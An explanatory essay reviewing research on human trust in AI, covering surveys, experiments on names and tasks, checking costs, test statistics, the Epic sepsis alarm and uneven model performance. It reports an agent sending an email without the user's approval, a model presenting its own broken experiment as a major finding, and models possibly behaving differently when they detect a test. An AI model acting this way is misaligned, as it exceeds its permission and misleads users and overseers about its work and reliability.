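*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were typically more open to using AI. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. Their openness did not come from thinking AI more capable or more ethical. Someone who knows that a language model predicts text from patterns in its training data may feel less awe.

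Both findings can be true. Using AI often can make people feel competent without teaching them how it works, and people who like AI may both use it more and rate their own knowledge more highly. The findings also concern different outcomes. Openness to using AI is closer to an intention to rely on it than to trust, since a person can be keen to try a chatbot they don't particularly trust.

Neither result shows whose trust is better calibrated, because a knowledgeable person who avoids a reliable system is no better calibrated than a novice who follows an unreliable one.

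### Culture and country

International surveys find that trust in AI differs widely between countries. The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

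Cvetkovic and colleagues found a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in AI was highest in Brazil (4.55) and South Africa (4.45) and lowest in Ireland (3.01). But one company recruited the participants in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, and another recruited those in the other six countries. Average trust was higher in every country in the second group than in any country in the first. The second group's participants were also younger, with average ages of 37 to 47 by country, compared with 49 to 52 in the first group. Some of the apparent difference between countries could come from whom each company recruited.

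The study was better suited to comparing people within each country. In all twelve countries, people with favourable attitudes to AI trusted it more. This is unsurprising, since believing that society will benefit from AI partly implies trusting it. Less obviously, people in every country also trusted AI more if they felt that new technology brought them closer to people who mattered to them. This doesn't clearly support the social view, because the question was about feeling close to other people through technology, for example on a video call with a grandchild, and not about feeling close to an AI.

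Another difficulty is that people in different countries may use rating scales differently. Some may tend to agree with statements or choose the ends of a scale, whatever the question. The study by Zhang and colleagues partly checks for this, because participants rated people and AI on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Whom or what participants rated | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
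| Embodied AI | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| Disembodied AI | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Participants in both countries gave people almost the same ratings, but Chinese participants rated AI about 0.6 points higher than Americans did. A general habit of giving high ratings probably doesn't explain the gap, because it would have raised the ratings of people too. The samples might explain it, since about 96% of the Chinese participants had a university degree or were studying for one, compared with about 71% of the Americans. Both groups were young volunteers from online survey platforms.

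In both countries, AI ranked below close friends and well above strangers. A person may call a robot vacuum cleaner trustworthy because it cleans the floor and a friend trustworthy because the friend keeps secrets, so this ranking does not show that people see AI as a kind of acquaintance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people judge embodied AI partly as they judge other people, while Americans treat all AI as a tool. Part of their evidence is that readiness to trust people helped to explain trust in embodied AI in China but not in the United States. However, the scale for this readiness was unreliable in the American sample, so they could easily have missed a real effect there. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for checking whether the questions on a scale measure the same thing, was 0.72 in China but only 0.26 in the United States. Alpha is usually between 0 and 1, and researchers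 often want at least 0.7.

The problem may be that the questions mean different things to different groups. One statement was about preferring to trust others even at the risk of suffering for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may have read it as a moral ideal and Americans as a judgment about when trust is sensible. Careful translation can't solve this, because people may still interpret equivalent words differently.

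The ratings give little support to the idea that a physical body matters more in China than in the United States. Embodied AI scored 0.18 points higher than disembodied AI in China and 0.20 points higher in the United States. The examples of embodied AI also ranged from smart speakers to military robots, so participants may have been rating different things.

### Which factors carry over

Afroogh and colleagues claim that human-based factors have "more or less similar" effects whatever the technology. This holds up best for readiness to trust machines, since people who have more of it also tend to trust an AI system that works. For age, gender and personality, the claim is plausible but not very informative, because factors that hardly matter for any technology will look similar for all of them.

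The link between trust in other people and trust in AI supports the social view less than it first appears to. Studies do not always find this link, it is usually small when they do, and it has also been found with earlier automation. In an experiment by Pearson and colleagues (2016), a person and an automated tool gave participants conflicting advice about the safest route for a military convoy. Participants with a more trusting disposition trusted both advisers more.

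The sense that AI is magical is more likely to be a factor specific to AI, since few people feel awe at a thermostat. Loneliness and attachment style may be such factors too. Distrust of people is less clearly specific to AI, because it could make any machine that replaces a person more attractive. For example, a customer who expects shop assistants to overcharge may prefer a self-service till. But distrust of people may matter more often with AI, because a chatbot can stand in for many more people than a till can, including a doctor, a friend or a priest.

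Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Participants in Brazil trusted social media companies much more than those in Ireland did (4.03 compared with 2.45), so their greater trust in AI may be part of a broader confidence in technology and the companies behind it. To find out whether culture affects trust in AI differently from trust in other machines, researchers would also have to ask about lifts, autopilots and other machines that people have used for decades.

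## Whether the situation matters in the same way for AI

Afroogh and colleagues expect context-based factors, like human-based ones, to affect trust in much the same way whatever the technology. Pooled averages are a poor test of this. Yu's meta-analysis found almost no average link between a task's risk and trust in AI, but risk could still raise trust in some situations and lower it in others. Other studies examine one feature of the situation at a time, or keep the situation fixed and change only the name of the system.

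### The kind of task

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks, which call for opinion or intuition, than with objective ones, which involve measurable facts. Later work partly supports this. For *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues asked 397 people, most of them British, to rate how well a system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, where 3 meant equally well and 5 meant better. In their statistical model, AI scored about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 3.7 for identifying faces, but only 2.1 for evaluating job interviews and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness.

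Some of the scores in between fit this pattern less well. Shopping recommendations depend on taste, yet they scored 3.0. Predicting whether an offender will commit another crime scored only 2.6, although the prediction can later be checked. The four lowest-scoring tasks all involve judging or treating an individual person, so participants may have cared more about this than about whether a task was objective. The scores also reflect opinions about ability, which are closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust.

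Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, found differences in trust that the distinction between objective and subjective tasks does not predict. Across three online experiments, 823 participants each decided ten cases after seeing advice. The cases were loan applications, simulated X-rays, or images of containers at a chemical plant. For the X-rays and containers, participants estimated how much of an image was a certain colour or brightness, which has a single correct answer. Loan decisions required judgement about income, debts and family circumstances. Yet participants trusted their adviser most with loans, at 80 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for the X-rays and 71 for the containers.

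Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants saw a bad loan as less dangerous than a missed cancer or a leaking container, or found the loan decisions easier. Under either explanation, the type of task would matter indirectly, through another factor such as the stakes. The averages also include human advisers, so the pattern is not unique to machines.

### A bird app when more is at stake

Merlin is a free phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 regular users, ranging from novices to experts in both birds and AI. Most said the app was right nine or ten times out of ten. On ordinary outings they used it whenever they had the chance, since it took almost no effort and they could ignore a doubtful answer.

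Kim and colleagues then asked the same people to imagine taking a sick bird to a vet who could not tell what species it was. A wrong identification could lead to the wrong treatment. Some would still recommend Merlin, though one wanted a "triple check" of its answer. Others would not use it for this job, although their general opinion of Merlin had not changed.

The higher stakes were only part of the reason. One participant reasoned that if neither they nor the vet could recognise a bird, it must be hard to identify, so Merlin would probably fail too. Another pointed out that sick birds are often young, and young birds are harder for everybody to identify. A third, who knew a lot about AI, could imagine Merlin "doing something crazy" because they assumed its developers had not trained it on sick birds. The imagined case therefore raised both the stakes and the difficulty, so the interviews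 cannot separate their effects. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and might act differently in a real clinic.

An unusual situation gives more reason to doubt a system that learned from data than one that follows written rules, as with the two sepsis alarms. Few users know enough about AI to realize this.

### Time pressure and workload

Kim and colleagues also asked about a game show in which contestants win or lose money by identifying birds. Several participants said they would use Merlin if they had to answer quickly (one gave the example of 30 seconds), but with more time they would use a field guide or ask other birdwatchers. The time pressure ruled out these alternatives without making Merlin seem more accurate to them.

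Heavy workload has a similar effect. Wickens noted that busy people use automation they distrust, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. But when a decision aid is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time, people may do worse with it than without it.

Both effects concern reliance more than trust, and neither depends on how the machine works internally. A tired accountant who accepts a chatbot's answer is behaving much like a busy operator who relies on an automatic controller.

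### The cost of checking

Many Merlin users trusted the app but still checked its identifications. They compared their photo with the reference photos in the app, looked for a bird they had only heard, or sent the result to a more experienced birdwatcher. One user never added a bird to their personal records based only on a sound identification. Novices could not always check, because if they could not see the bird, they had no way to tell whether Merlin was wrong.

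Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, about two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Summarising (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01) scored highest, while entertainment (2.22) and finding sources (2.19) scored lowest. Low stakes did not guarantee trust, since entertainment scored low even though a poor result there does little harm.

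Four students also gave interviews. One trusted ChatGPT to find errors in code "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Running the program checks the answer with no extra work, and a failed attempt leaves the student no worse off. But easy checking can also lower trust. Another student lost trust in ChatGPT after looking up its references and finding that some did not exist. Checking is therefore better understood as a way to calibrate trust than as a way to raise it. Many chatbots now link to their sources, so the low score for finding them may be out of date.

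Students who trusted ChatGPT more for finding sources also tended to trust it more overall (a rank correlation of 0.31). Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign that students rely too much on confident output. It could equally mean that trusting students give higher ratings, or that students who had never come across a false reference had less reason to doubt ChatGPT.

### Colleagues, employers and reputations

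Yu's meta-analysis found a strong correlation between social influence and trust in AI. The Merlin interviews suggest how other people might influence trust. Most participants knew that the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected research institution, had developed the app, and they assumed the lab had built it properly without knowing how it worked. One novice inferred from the number of users that Merlin must be accurate. Lee and See give a similar example of trusting an unknown engineer because of the profession's training and rules.

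Other people can also do the checking. A user with a friend who knows birds can trust Merlin's output more selectively than a user who is alone. In workplaces, the employer decides whether anyone has time to check. Kim and colleagues cite Widder and colleagues' case study of engineers who used an autonomous programming tool in high-stakes work. The engineers' trust depended partly on the social setting and the organisation's procedures, as well as on the tool.

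The evidence on colleagues' influence is thinner than the evidence on tasks. Interviews and surveys cannot show whether colleagues lead people to trust AI or whether people who trust AI end up among like-minded colleagues. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary what participants hear from their colleagues about the same system.

### Changing only the name

Many experiments on AI give participants only a short description of a system, so its name may be most of what they know about it. If researchers randomly assign people to read versions of the same scenario that differ only in the system's name, any reliable difference in trust must come from what people associate with the name, because the technology is the same in every version or does not exist.

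In a second study with 622 participants, Langer and colleagues repeated part of a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee. Each participant read about one of two decisions. In one, a system uses data on which parts have broken down to assign a factory worker to check a machine part. In the other, it evaluates a call-centre worker from the content and tone of recorded calls. The table shows average trust in the decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

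| Who or what decides | Assigning work | Evaluating work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |

The name given to a system affected how much participants trusted it. For evaluating work, they trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than "artificial intelligence", but for assigning work they trusted the statistical model least. The name could also change a study's conclusion. Min Kyung Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm for assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four names participants trusted the manager significantly more.

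The terms "artificial intelligence" and "automated system" did not differ reliably in either task, even though participants in the first study thought of AI as more complex, more capable and more like a human than an automated system. If human-likeness alone increased trust, "artificial intelligence" should have scored higher.

The meta-analyses could not compare a learned system with a fixed-rule system on the same task with the same errors. Rieger and colleagues came closer to that comparison. Each participant read that their advice came from either an AI that used deep neural networks and learned parameters, an established decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague. The advice was identical, and all participants read that it was more than 90% reliable. The table shows their trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

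| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Fixed-algorithm system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulated X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the colleague more in every task and trusted the two machines almost equally. For half of the participants, the seventh piece of advice was obviously wrong, such as recommending a full loan to someone with no job and large debts. The error lowered trust in the X-ray and container tasks, but no more for machines than for the colleague. An older theory predicts a larger drop for machines, because people expect them to be perfect and so forgive their mistakes less readily than human ones.

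This is good evidence for the continuity view as an account of users' first impressions, but weaker evidence about learning itself. Participants saw only ten cases, and learning from data did not change how the systems behaved in any of them. The description of the fixed system in the loan task also mentioned earlier loan data, which made the contrast less sharp.

How much people trust AI relative to humans depends on which human it is compared with. In a later X-ray experiment, reported in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), participants trusted a human expert most, then AI, then a human novice. Doctors may respond differently. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment in which physicians reviewed eight cases with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist.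 According to AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the physicians rated the advice more highly when they thought it came from AI.

Whether people imagine receiving advice or being judged also matters. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey asked participants how willing they would be to have their own case decided solely by an AI, a fixed system or a human. For loans, both machines now scored higher than the human (3.7 and 3.9 compared with 2.8 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because people expect machines to be less biased. All three averages were below the midpoint, so participants generally disliked all the options.

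*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, IZA Institute of Labor Economics, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 1,491 US adults. One group read about advances in AI and the other about scientific advances that did not involve AI. The AI group reported less trust, by 0.75 standard deviations in linguistics, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

Unlike the other experiments, this one cannot isolate the effect of the word "AI", because the two groups read about different topics. In linguistics, one group read about the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other read about how babies learn language from rhythm. In dating, one group read about companion chatbots such as Replika, and the other read about the brain chemistry of love. Someone can believe a finding about brain chemistry and still dislike the idea of a chatbot as a partner, even if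 it isn't called AI. The small gap in medicine is more informative because both groups read about work against cancer. It suggests that high stakes don't necessarily make people especially wary of AI when they can see a large benefit.

### Agents that act without asking

In most of these experiments, a person made the final decision. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) found that people trusted fully automated decisions, such as those about hiring and bonuses, less than human ones, but trusted a human and machine together about as much as a human alone. AI agents make this difference important in everyday life because they can both make decisions and carry them out.

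Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to delegate to OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
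| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check it is complete | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the email far more than any other task, including the assignment, where the stakes were highest. A student could look at the chosen file before handing it in, but could not take back an email the professor had already received.

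All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, though most thought the text was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still expected it to stop for a review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had not acted without permission. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, such an agent has ability but falls short on something closer to integrity. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a new file.

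Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students reacted to an action that was irreversible and visible to someone else, but they acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. Students also thought the agent did worst on the email, which could explain some of their lower trust. Poor quality is a less convincing explanation for their wish to approve the email before it was sent, because so many complained specifically about the missing preview. A better experiment would have the agent write the same email twice, once saving it as a draft and once sending it immediately.

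### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple comparison of costs shows why the same person might check an agent's email and accept its schedule. Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, a mistake that goes through costs the user L, a check catches a mistake with probability q, and the check itself costs c. Checking is then worthwhile if

q × p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/(qL)

Suppose that reading a draft email takes one minute, that a bad email would take an hour of apologies to fix, and that the student would notice nine mistakes out of ten. The student should read the draft if the chance that it is bad is above a threshold of 1/(0.9 × 60), or about 2%. Checking a schedule might take five minutes, while a mistake would waste only ten because the student can still change the plan later. The threshold is then 5/(0.9 × 10), or about 56%, so the student can accept the schedule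 without checking it unless the chance of a mistake is higher than that.

L depends on the stakes and on whether a mistake can be undone. Workload raises c, because a busy person's time is worth more. For a novice birdwatcher, q may be close to zero. Checking without help is then pointless however often the app is wrong, though asking an expert may still be worthwhile. The comparison leaves out people's wish to make the final decision about messages sent in their own name, which the students seemed to value for its own sake.

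Users also learn about p by checking, so they may sensibly check a new agent often and a familiar one rarely. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, build this into a game between users and AI developers that lasts r rounds. They define trust as monitoring less often, which makes it a behaviour and so closer to reliance than to the attitude Lee and See had in mind. One kind of user checks every round until the developer has behaved well θ times in a row, and afterwards checks only with probability s. If each check costs ε, the average cost per round with a safe developer is

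ε × [θ + (r − θ)s]/r

With 100 rounds, a threshold of ten and a 10% chance of checking after that, this comes to 0.19ε. On average, the user checks 81% less often than with constant checking, but still checks occasionally after the threshold.

Developers in the game respond to what users do. A safe product costs a developer an extra k to make, while an unsafe one brings a penalty v. If users never check, an unsafe developer keeps its customers and earns more than a safe one whenever v is smaller than k. If users check, they leave an unsafe developer after the first round, so it earns almost nothing over a long game. But once all developers are safe, users who never check do best, since they get the same product without the cost of checking. As more users copy them, unsafe products can become profitable again unless v is larger than k.

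Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The third occurs when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking is still easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. They conclude that regulators should keep it easy for users to check.

Checking is easier in the game than in practice, because each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout and the first check reveals which. A real agent may send 50 good emails and then a terrible one, and a real company can change its product after winning people's trust.

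### What carries over from older automation

The cost comparison works the same way whether or not a machine has learned from data. A milk plant operator could use it to decide how closely to watch a pump, and time pressure, workload and stakes would affect that decision as they would with AI. Afroogh and colleagues' claim looks sound for these factors.

The figures from Langer and colleagues allow a more direct test of how the kind of task affects trust. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, compared with 2.09 points for an "automated system" and only 0.77 for a human manager. The difference between the two machine labels could easily be due to chance. People in this study disliked having a machine judge a worker, and calling the machine AI made little difference.

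The situations have changed more than people's responses to them. An autopilot or a pump controller does one kind of job in one kind of place, and its operators are usually trained to use it. A student may use a chatbot to summarise an article, find a bug and look up a reference within an hour, and these tasks differ in their stakes, the chance of error and the effort needed to check the result. Contextual factors therefore matter more often with a general-purpose AI, even if each one affects trust in the same way as before.

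Users of AI agents have to ask what the agent is allowed to do, a question that operators of older machines seldom faced. Autopilots also take irreversible actions, but their designers fixed the range of those actions in advance, and pilots learn it. The students did not know that OpenClaw would save a file until they found it. A simple program that learned nothing could cause the same trouble if it had access to someone's email, so this problem comes from how many things an agent can do.

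## Whether a learned system's accuracy and reliability can be established

To decide whether an AI agent's email is worth checking, a user needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. This is the probability p that was taken as given in the earlier comparison. A person can guess p from experience, but a hospital or a regulator usually wants evidence before anyone relies on the system. If even developers and professional testers can't determine p, the learned-systems view is right about something important, regardless of how users behave.

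### What a test score measures

Suppose a learned system gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right, so its accuracy is 95%. Another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different score. For a score A on n cases, the usual 95% confidence interval is

A ± 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n)

which here runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use.

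Now suppose that 900 of the test cases were common ones, of which the system got 98% right, and 100 were rare ones, of which it got 68% right. If w is the share of rare cases, then

accuracy = 0.98(1 − w) + 0.68w = 0.98 − 0.30w

In the test, rare cases made up 10% of the total (w = 0.1), which gives an accuracy of 95%. If they make up 40% of real use, accuracy falls to 86%, far outside the interval, even though the system is the same. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases that developers trained or tested a system on and the cases it is used on.

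Developers who know about the rare cases can publish both scores and let each customer calculate the accuracy for their own mix. But the 68% comes from only 100 cases, so its interval is about 59% to 77%, and a customer with 40% rare cases could conclude only that accuracy is probably between 82% and 90%. Kinds of cases missing from the test are a bigger problem, because the test doesn't measure accuracy on them at all. If they make up 5% of use, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 95%, even if the system performs as expected on everything else.

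The same arithmetic applies to a written rule, but a written rule's weak spots are easier to find. A doctor who reads the written sepsis rule can see that a patient with a broken arm may set it off. With a large learned model, developers often discover a weak spot only when the model fails there. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives examples from the computer vision of the time. A system might not recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash, and four small stickers on a stop sign could make a model classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Engineers usually responded by collecting more training examples. Cummings doubted that they could ever collect enough, because every new sensor or condition required more. Vision systems have improved a great deal since then, but nobody could have found these weaknesses by reading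 the models' parameters.

### Showing that failures are rare

An accuracy of 95% is plenty for identifying birds and useless for controlling brakes. To show that a system hardly ever fails, testers run it many times and hope to see no failures at all. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

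(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 trials.

A short record of success is therefore weak evidence of reliability. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes the Patriot, an American air-defence system that could fire missiles automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. That record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

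The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers write 100 questions about each of 300 contracts and a language model answers all 30,000 correctly. If the model tends to get either all or none of the questions about a contract right, the 30,000 answers provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on its error rate is nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. Rewording the same question many times has the same problem.

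Some models may behave differently when they identify a situation as a test, a problem that does not arise in testing pumps or brakes. In that case, even a very long record of tests without failures could be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

### Equal scores, different systems

Even with a large and well-chosen test, developers may not be able to determine which of several models to release. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back test data. The models have learned different ways of getting the same cases right, and the differences show only when conditions change.

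D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth = β − 1/D

where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks reveal the growth rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.45 with D = 4. The two versions fit the early data equally well. But in the first, each infected person initially infects three others, and about 30% of the population is ill at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.8 others, and the peak is about 12%. More data from the same weeks would not help anyone choose between them.

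Neural networks have far more parameters, so they leave much more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order the training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photos, but their accuracy differed much more on blurred or otherwise degraded photos. They also trained several models to detect eye disease in photos of the retina. These models were about equally accurate on the usual test, but their accuracy varied more on photos from a type of camera not represented in the training data.

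This is old work on models much smaller than today's, but the logic doesn't depend on size. Underspecification also makes distribution shift harder to deal with. In the example with common and rare cases, developers could measure accuracy on both groups. With underspecification, they may be choosing between two models by chance, because the test has no cases on which the models differ. A tester who can guess which conditions will change can add suitable cases, such as photos from a new camera, but that guess has to be based on knowledge of hospitals and cameras rather than on the test scores.

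### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

Epic's sepsis alarm shows how much worse a system can perform in actual use than in its developer's tests. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the alarm when a team led by Andrew Wong published an outside test in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The alarm scored 0.63 in that test. At the alert level the hospital used, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it went off for 18% of all patients.

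*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies of the alarm, with a total of 922,754 patients, and arrived at 0.65. Michigan's poor result was therefore not just bad luck. Almost none of the variation between the results looked like chance, so the alarm did work better in some hospitals than in others. The review also covers Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions, for which the developer had reported 0.73 and outside studies averaged 0.70. The developer's figure held up for this model but not for the alarm, and it took outside studies to show that.

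Distribution shift may not fully explain version 1's results. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that one problem was "nonclinical outcome labels", meaning that the record of which patients had sepsis did not come from clinical signs. The developer's score may therefore have been accurate for those labels rather than for sepsis as identified by clinical signs.

Version 2 also did better in this respect. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 at their four health systems. However, on the developer's advice, they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, so the scores do not cover some of the patients who fell ill fastest. In August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2, while more than 100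 still used version 1.

An alarm that works equally well everywhere can still look unreliable in hospitals where the condition it detects is less common. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases at the chosen threshold and raised no alert for 88% of patients without sepsis. About 6% of patients there had sepsis, and 26% of alerts were correct. If only 2% of a hospital's patients had sepsis, about 9% of alerts would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

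### Uneven performance in current models

Language models raise the same problem over a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grades the results against the standard it sets for employees.

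Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models in October each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They warn that every piece of work at this level would need revision or be rejected. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including new versions of October's two best, and again none met the standard.

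| Measure | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1) | | |
| Epoch's index, overall | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch's index, software engineering only | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's own work | 65% | 65% |
| November versions (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2) | | |
| Epoch's index, overall | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work | 65% | 82% |

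*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, gives the index figures for the earlier versions. The two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's work, though a customer who looked only at the overall index in November would have thought them interchangeable. The gap was measured on a few tasks from one employer, and it might be smaller or reversed elsewhere.

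Another test ranks them the other way round. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering. The benchmark averages about 19 tasks per field. If each task were pass or fail, a score of 50% in one field would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%, so the ranking within a field could easily change with different tasks.

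The tests themselves vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Success can vary just as much within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the coding agents that its researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that between August and mid-October these agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing code for running models. An overall success rate would not show how reliable the agents are at either task.

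OpenAI also found that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they have learned to delegate more of the tasks that suit the agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement. Users choose which tasks to give a general-purpose system, so its accuracy in use depends partly on their judgment.

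### What an update does to the evidence

Epoch published its October results on Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and by the next month both models had successors. How much of the old evidence still applies to the new models depends on how rare failures have to be.

Suppose the old version is wrong in a share e of cases, and the new version gives a different answer in a share d. The new version's error rate must then lie between e − d and e + d, since at worst every changed answer was right before and is wrong now. If e is 5% and d is 1%, the new version is wrong in 4% to 6% of cases, so most of the old evidence still applies. But if testers had shown that the old version failed only once in 10,000 cases, a d of 1% means that the new one could fail about once in 100, which makes the old evidence almost useless.

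Testers can measure d without knowing any right answers, because they only compare the two versions' outputs. To keep a claim of 1 in 10,000 roughly intact, they would need about 30,000 independent cases in which the versions never disagree. Retraining a large model will usually change far more answers than this allows. The comparison is also harder for chatbots, because two answers to the same question rarely match word for word and somebody has to decide whether they differ in substance.

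An engineer who edits a short written rule, such as the one for sepsis, may be able to prove where d is zero without testing.

Developers can reuse old test cases after an update, but the cases become less useful over time. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, much as schools prepare students for a standardised exam. The score then rises more than the ability it is supposed to measure, and testers need new cases.

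### Older software could not pass the test either

People who hold the continuity view have a good reply to much of this: testing could never show that conventional software was extremely reliable either. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies side by side would still take about 340 years.

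A common proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, the versions would rarely all fail together. Butler and Finelli answered that nobody can assume independence, since programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and that testing for independence takes as long as testing the whole system.

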